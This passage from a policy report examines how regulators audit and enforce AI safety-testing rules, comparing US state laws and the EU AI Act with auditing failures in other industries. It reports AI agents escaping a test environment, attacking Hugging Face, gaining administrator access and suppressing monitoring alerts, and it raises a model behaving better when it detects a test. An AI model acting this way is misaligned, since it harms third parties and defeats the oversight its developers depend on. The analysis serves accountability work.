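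The researchers left about half of the plants under the existing system. For the rest, they changed several things at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat some of the auditor's measurements, which is known as a back-check. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to the trial attracting more honest people.

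Emissions from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the biggest polluters made most of the cuts. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act on honest reports, since it could order them to close.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that the auditors' lying had little to do with incompetence, since they measured pollution properly when they had a reason to.

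### With a handful of clients

Illinois's rules resemble the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. A ban on paying auditors according to their findings doesn't help much if an auditor expects to lose the client after an unfavourable report. Utah is also considering mandatory audits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, told a panel on 1 December that lawmakers there were discussing how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

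Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a filing fee, and a legislature could fund audits in a similar way. The sums are small for these companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's investigation used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, according to the news item from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will require to hire an auditor. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. With money from a central pool, an investigator could buy its own credits and choose another company's model.

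Random assignment of auditors would help less than it did in Gujarat. There were hundreds of plants there, so an auditor who upset one client could expect plenty of work from others. If there were only five large AI developers of equal size, each would account for a fifth of the market, and an auditor would soon be assigned the same one again. Developers could also offer jobs to the auditor's staff, which is why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and industry. Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor, as long as the developer couldn't veto the assignment.

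Back-checks would work well for some questions. A second team could rescore a random sample of transcripts from the cyber evaluation and compare its count with the auditor's. The FRONTIER Act would allow something similar, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. An engineer in Gujarat could measure a chimney's pollution directly with a probe, but nobody has an equivalent measurement of whether a safety framework is adequate, so a back-check on that question would produce only a second opinion. With so few developers, a regulator would also struggle to tell a lenient auditor from one whose clients happened to be careful.

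### Whether there will be auditors by 2028

Technology industry groups, including NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed the Illinois audit as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to undergo the audits, endorsed the bill. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a narrower argument on the panel with Fiefia. He wanted lawmakers to first define what an audit would measure and against which standards, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

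NYU Stern considers the industry's argument weak. The audit duty begins about eighteen months after Illinois passed its law, and NYU Stern expects the duty to encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods. Companies have little reason to train auditors until somebody has to hire them. Auditors in Illinois will also mainly check whether a company did what it promised, and auditors in other fields have long experience with this kind of check.

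Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the audit provisions don't identify any such standards for frontier AI or require a state agency to write them. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency agency issue guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, although the guidance wouldn't be binding. Without such guidance, the first auditors and their clients will largely decide for themselves how many transcripts to read and whether to rerun any tests.

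California's certified organisations could help fill the gap if developers used them for the Illinois audit. But the deadline for certifying them is 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement begins.

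## What regulators can demand and penalise, and what they have done

The European Commission can demand a developer's test records, test the model itself, order changes and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. It gained these powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first demands that month. The American state laws are much weaker. In California and New York, the maximum fine for one violation is less than the largest developers' revenue for one hour. California has sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents during testing, but it brought the case under unfair competition and nuisance laws that are far older than SB 53.

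### The Commission's powers over AI models

The Commission's AI Office can use four articles of the AI Act, which roughly follow one another.

The AI Office would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the imaginary cyber evaluation, the office could ask for all 400 transcripts and the scoring program, then count the 45 crashes itself. If the company had already deleted the transcripts, it could hand over only its description of the test. The office might argue that the deletion was a breach, but the Act's documentation duties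 don't mention raw outputs.

If the information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API (the connection that other software uses to send prompts to a model) or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. This power depends much less on the company's records. Officials could try better prompts, allow more attempts and find out whether the model was more dangerous than the company reported. But they couldn't use a new test to find out what the company's managers knew when they released the model.

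Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its documentation duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may talk with the provider first, and if the provider offers suitable commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

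Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The same ceiling applies to a provider that breaks the underlying rules, ignores a request, answers it misleadingly, refuses access to its model or fails to take a measure under Article 93. This is sensible, because if obstruction carried a much smaller fine than the breach, a company hiding a breach would do better to obstruct.

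None of these four articles lets officials enter a developer's offices and copy its test logs. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, which include products that a company builds on its own model. An inspection concerning a chatbot might therefore uncover evidence about the underlying model. But many of the engineers who ran the tests work in California, where EU inspectors have no authority.

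### The first EU requests

Published accounts of the first requests disagree on their date and legal force. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026 and gives their title as "Simple request for information". The article on Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding.

The earlier date is more likely. It was a Monday, while 29 August was a Saturday, and Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office.

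The requests seem to have been binding, although the Commission's title for them suggests otherwise. In EU competition law, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission adopts a formal decision requiring the information, the company must reply. Mondaq describes the same distinction for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. For models, however, Article 91 requires the provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. A provider that ignored a request might argue that the title led it to believe an answer was voluntary, and no court has yet considered that argument.

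Only one of the two groups of requests concerned safety testing. That group covered models' safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients or said how many there were. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

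The other group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. These companies were asked to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. The figure of 30 therefore doesn't show how many developers had to answer questions about their safety tests. That number is probably smaller, since few companies build the most advanced models.

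Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests show that it now expects providers to have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which covers model evaluations.

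No fine or formal finding based on the developers' answers had become public by early December. Three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the absence of either is weak evidence about how the developers answered.

### What an American attorney general can demand

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and O'Melveny gives the maximum as $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers aren't subject to the penalty.

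SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect test records. The attorney general can still demand them without suing, because California's Government Code allows investigative subpoenas, which are formal orders to produce documents or testify. If a company refuses or hands over too little, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. This power covers all kinds of business and applies whether or not a law required the company to create the record, but a company that never kept its transcripts can truthfully reply that it has none.

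From January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general has also long been able to subpoena businesses suspected of repeated fraud or illegal conduct. As in California, investigators will need some reason to suspect a problem before these powers are much use, and the published summaries may not provide one.

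After 2028, Illinois's attorney general will have a better starting point than investigators in California, who have to work out where to look from a system card. Illinois will receive each large developer's audit report, and even in a redacted copy, a negative conclusion or a list of material deviations would show investigators where to look.

All of this also depends on Congress not overriding the state laws.

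### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI says it discovered it had lost control only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November.

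The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. It describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one in which they gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

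OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face incident "only one of 80 known incidents", but the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but outsiders can't tell without the records of each one.

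In its complaint, the state says it subpoenaed such records from OpenAI and received very little: publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. It says the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has yet to prove them, and no court has ruled on them.

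OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In a reply to the Associated Press (2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the state.

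The two accounts of the investigation may both be true, since a company can brief officials repeatedly and still give them few documents. But the company chooses what to explain in a briefing, so an investigator needs the logs to check whether it miscounted or left something out. The sides disagree more directly about severity. The state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

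Even full cooperation might not produce a complete record. According to the state, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during any of the 80 incidents, the logs could have gaps that nobody at the company knows about.

California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties.

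The lawsuit may produce more records than the subpoena did. In discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, OpenAI would have to hand over relevant documents, its staff might have to testify under oath, and a judge could punish it for withholding evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may never see that account if the two sides settle before trial.

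Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, though Myrow warns that this could take years. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint effort by several states to get answers. A demand to preserve records matters more for AI tests than in an industry where the law already requires companies to keep them. Once OpenAI received one, it could no longer treat deleting the Hugging Face records as routine.

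### Why the state did not sue under SB 53

The lawsuit's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's title page cites only the statutes behind these two claims.

SB 53 could still play a part in the first claim, since a business that breaks almost any other law also commits an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum.

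The main reason is probably that SB 53 barely covers what went wrong. It sets no standard for how securely a company must contain a model during a test, so a developer with a vague framework could lose control of its agents without violating it.

The reporting duty didn't help either, because the state said the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, but only if the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from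 a single incident. Hundreds of agents attacking another company for two days might seem to show an increase in such a risk, but a lawyer could plausibly argue otherwise.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his original, stricter bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

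The older laws also offer wider remedies and cover more kinds of statements. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the Unfair Competition Law allows a judge to order a company to change its practices and return money it obtained unfairly. The Unfair Competition Law also covers any business statement likely to mislead the public, including a general assurance that a test environment is secure, whereas SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

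To prove a public nuisance, however, the state has to persuade a court that the harm from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value, and no court has decided that question for AI tests. Proving that a company failed to publish a required document would be much simpler. If SB 53 had required large developers to log every loss of control and produce the logs on request, the state could have penalised OpenAI for missing or withheld records without proving that its tests endangered the public.

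Prosecutors pick the claims they think they can prove, and this state says it still lacks most of the evidence, so its choice of laws doesn't mean that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if breaking it costs more, on average, than it gains:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that a regulator detects and proves the violation, F is the penalty and G is the company's gain from breaking the rule. The table applies this to a company with annual revenue of $40 billion and a 10% chance of getting caught.

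| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time the company needs to earn it | Average cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, one violation by one defendant | $2,500 | 2 seconds | $250 |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes | $100,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days | $120 million |

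Suppose the company runs the imaginary cyber evaluation, gets a true result of 20.3% and faces a two-week delay while it adds safeguards. If the delay would cost it 1% of its revenue over those two weeks, it would gain about $15 million by reporting 18% instead. One SB 53 penalty couldn't deter it, even if it were certain to get caught. The maximum EU fine would deter it if the chance of getting caught exceeded about 1.3%. If the delay would cost 10% of that revenue, the chance would have to exceed about 13%.

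SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million weighs most heavily on the smallest companies the law covers. A developer that barely qualifies as large, with annual revenue of $500 million, earns $1 million in about 17.5 hours. The companies that build the most capable models tend to be much bigger, and the same fine is trivial for them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to California. The EU figure is a maximum, fines must be proportionate, and the Commission is unlikely to impose the full amount for one miscounted test. A company may also commit many violations of SB 53 at once. If it repeats a false figure in a system card, a summary to the state and a statement on its website, a court might count three violations.

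Penalties of $2,500 can add up to a large sum if a court counts enough violations. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted each of more than 240,000 misleading communications. The state would need 480,000 violations at $2,500 each to reach $1.2 billion against one OpenAI defendant. It might reach that number if a court counted every customer who saw a misleading safety claim, but the total would be tiny if the court counted only the claims themselves.

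Court orders may worry a developer more than fines. A judge who made OpenAI rebuild its test environments before training another model could delay it by months. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from a market of about 450 million people. An order to surrender profits would take away what a company gained by breaking the rule. If the court could measure that gain accurately, a company would gain little from breaking the rule unless it escaped detection.

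A developer that falsifies a safety test also risks its reputation. Business customers and governments may avoid it, and its own researchers may leave. But this can happen only if they find out. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face had reported the attack before any regulator acted, whereas a false score in a system card has no victim to report it.

The formula also assumes that someone calculates. In the cyber evaluation, the company may never have noticed that its scoring program counted crashes as failures. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can't directly deter a mistake, but they could encourage companies to check their scores more carefully. The exemption weakens that incentive unless a court decides that failing to check was unreasonable.

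### How a regulator finds out

Some violations are much easier to detect than others. If a large developer releases a model without a system card, anyone can see that it is missing, and the attorney general can prove it quickly. If the developer publishes a false figure, somebody has to compare it with the underlying records. If it ran ten tests and reported one, its published documents may give no sign of the other nine. Fines that would work well to deter developers from skipping a report may therefore do almost nothing to stop them from leaving out test results.

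Outsiders catch some problems by reading what companies publish. In February 2026, for instance, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

To go further, a regulator needs staff who understand the tests. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but they also work on policy, research funding and other parts of the AI Act. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. A few good hires would help, but reading the 400 transcripts in the cyber evaluation at half an hour each would take one investigator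 five working weeks. A system card may report dozens of tests, so most of the reading would have to be automated.

Incident reports can show investigators where to start. If a system card described a model as unable to attack a well-defended network and the model then attacked one, an official would have an obvious reason to ask for the original test. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will generally allow 72 hours. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was hurt, which makes the Code more useful than SB 53 for a case like Hugging Face.

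A developer can only report what it notices. In July, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert it while hundreds of its agents were attacking another company, so a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped until Hugging Face contacted it. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for businesses that build products on other companies' models. These businesses can complain formally under Article 89 of the AI Act, and according to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can lead to a request for information. Such businesses may notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation, but they are unlikely to discover that its developer discarded nine tests.

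An employee could reveal what a hash or a published summary can't, such as an unregistered test or a deleted file, because at least one engineer knows what happened in most such cases. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to contact it.

Whether they can do so safely depends on their job. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, but only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A member of the safety team who objected to the 18% figure would probably qualify. It is less clear whether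 a software engineer who maintained the test harness and saw someone delete the error messages would, and a contractor who scored the transcripts isn't an employee.

California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, so "illusion" is a little too strong. The engineer would have some protection if she reasonably believed that the company had published a false figure in violation of SB 53. The narrow definition matters more when the conduct is dangerous but legal. For example, SB 53 does not prohibit deleting every transcript the day after a release, and an engineer outside the safety team who reported the deletion might have no protection under either law. Large developers must also give qualifying employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, but this helps a regulator only if the concern is eventually reported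 outside the company.

The AI Office has its own whistleblower tool. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors and former staff as well as current employees. An engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce those rights against an American employer, so anonymity may matter more to her than legal protection. She could report the date of a test and the name of the folder that held its results without sending the transcripts. The AI Office could then request the folder under Article 91, and a company that falsely denied it existed would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover for the denial alone.

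## What happened when other industries' approval depended on a measurement

A company that needs a good test result before it can sell its product can improve the product or only the result. Carmakers and hospitals have improved only the result when a rule rewarded it, and employers in New York seem to have published mainly the results that suited them. Record-keeping rules have had more force in securities trading and in animal testing of drugs and chemicals. Inspectors in those fields can compare a report with the raw evidence, and a company that lacks the evidence is penalized, whatever the evidence would have shown.

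### Goodhart, Campbell and the cost of a reward

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, usually choosing whichever measure of it had tracked incomes and inflation most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this a more familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls his original remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

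Goodhart adds that the authorities can make things worse, because an official who has set a target wants to announce that companies have met it and so has a reason to overlook manipulation.

In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion, now known as Campbell's law. The more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, schools paid contractors according to how much struggling pupils improved on a test, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to questions on that test. The scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and rehearsing answers had taken time away from teaching.

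Both laws are rules of thumb that don't predict how much damage a particular reward will do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how the damage happens when an agent has two tasks and the employer can measure only one.

A small example shows how it works. A safety team has ten days before a release. It can spend them improving the model's score on an official test, or looking for dangers that the test doesn't cover. Either kind of work becomes more tedious the longer the team does it, so that after t days another day costs about t points of tedium. The company pays a bonus of b points for each day's improvement in the official score. The team will divide its time so that another day of either work is equally attractive:

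t − b = 10 − t, so t = 5 + b/2

Here t is the number of days spent on the official score. Suppose also that the release needs both kinds of work, so its safety depends on the days spent on one multiplied by the days spent on the other.

| Bonus | Days on the official score | Days on other dangers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

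A regulator who saw only the official score would see it improve with every increase in the bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's own version is more extreme because they assume that the agent cares only about the total amount of work, so even a small reward for the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since the builder would hurry at the expense of care. Real people are less extreme, and an engineer worried about a danger will probably keep looking for it without a bonus.

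Under this model, an employer can address the problem by weakening the reward, finding a way to measure the neglected task, or giving the two tasks to different people. A regulator can't easily weaken the reward, because a safety limit without consequences does very little. But it can punish missing records as well as bad scores, so that a company can't protect itself by having no records.

*Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows that a prediction formula can stay accurate when people manipulate its inputs, if its designer knows what the manipulation costs them and allows for that in advance. But regulators seldom know how much it would cost a company to fake a result.

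### A car that recognised the test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emissions limits. The Volkswagen diesels at issue were allowed to emit up to 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The certification test took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds.

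In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars, funded by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They measured emissions with portable equipment while driving. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which was evidence that diesel cars could meet it on the road.

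Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software turned the car's emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them afterwards. A language model that detects a safety test could similarly behave more safely during the test than afterwards, even if no one at the company intended it.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that achieved little. According to the EPA, it admitted using software to cheat emissions tests only when federal and Californian officials made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes including obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal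 and civil penalties. It paid far more to compensate customers and buy back cars.

Better records of the official tests would not have exposed this, because the laboratory results were accurate and a perfect log would have shown a car that met the limit. Someone had to test the car in conditions that the software would not detect as an official test.

The European Union has required road tests for new types of car since September 2017. It had begun work on them before the Volkswagen scandal, because other manufacturers' diesels also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that fifteen modern diesels emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit on the road. Roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from diesels that had to pass the road test. Emissions equipment also improved over those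 years, but the test gave manufacturers a stronger reason to fit it and leave it switched on.

### A law that employers can decide does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

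The audit measures an "impact ratio". If a tool passes 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although anyone who sued the employer could use the published ratio as evidence.

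*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what employers did in the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The others did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check, so a missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, uses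 one but considers it exempt, or had an audit and disliked the result. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers left out about a fifth of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups, because the rules let them omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked why.

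These signs suggest selective publication but don't prove it. Still, hiding a bad audit would be rational for an employer, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the theoretical maximum fine, which the study puts at $547,500 a year. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The city agency did little to change that calculation. The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the agency had looked at 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff routed only three correctly.

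An applicant who never sees a notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about, so few complaints don't necessarily mean that few people had a grievance. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better staff work should catch defective audits, but it will do less about missing ones while employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

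### Waiting times in England

From 2001, England's Department of Health gave public health organisations a yearly star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of target into one score. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and hospitals had to cut waiting times for treatment. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe the system as "targets and terror". The department published the ratings. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs, while highly rated organisations faced less inspection.

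Some of the improvement was probably real. Wales had broadly similar funding and goals, but it did not publish star ratings or tie sanctions to them. By 2002, hospital waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to the London School of Economics. Bevan, who worked there, concluded in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that they had not.

Staff also learned to meet the targets in ways that did not help patients. Some ambulance services' recorded response times clustered just below eight minutes, which no natural pattern of journeys would produce. Auditors in Gujarat had reported pollution readings clustered in the same way. English ambulance services also disagreed about when the clock started and which calls counted as life-threatening, so a service could improve its figures by changing a definition. Family doctors had a target to see patients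 within 48 hours, and many practices reportedly stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead.

The most serious harm was to patients whose waits no target covered. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result.

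Bevan and Hood point out that an official who sees that an organisation has met its target can't tell which of four things has happened. Everything may be going well. The organisation may have neglected whatever nobody measures. It may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, as happened under the 48-hour rule. Or it may have altered the data. They also expect honesty to erode, because managers who report their own failures see that colleagues who don't report theirs do better.

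A target also gives no one a reason to do better than it requires. Hospitals with short waits could let them lengthen to the permitted maximum without penalty. Similarly, a developer whose framework caps the cyberattack success rate at 20% gets no credit for reducing it from 19% to 5%.

The government published the last star ratings in 2005, but ambulance targets continued. Reviewers later changed the main target to seven minutes, measured until the right vehicle arrived, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. Until then, a service could meet the target by sending a paramedic on a motorcycle to a patient who needed an ambulance. Some patients with less urgent conditions, which had no target, had been waiting several hours.

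### Clinical trials: visible gaps and no fines

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the best one misleads doctors, much as an AI developer that files one safety test out of ten misleads regulators. Since 2007, American law has required sponsors of most drug and medical device trials, except the earliest-stage ones, to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors must generally post the results within a year of collecting the main data. If they don't comply, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines, originally up to $10,000 a day and since raised with inflation, and federal agencies can withhold research grants.

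Many sponsors missed the deadline. Monique Anderson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that, of 13,327 trials the law probably covered, sponsors had posted results for 13.4% within a year and 38.3% at any time. Some sponsors had legal grounds for delay, so the true rate of violation was lower than these figures suggest. After tighter rules took effect in 2017, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in the *Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% at some point.

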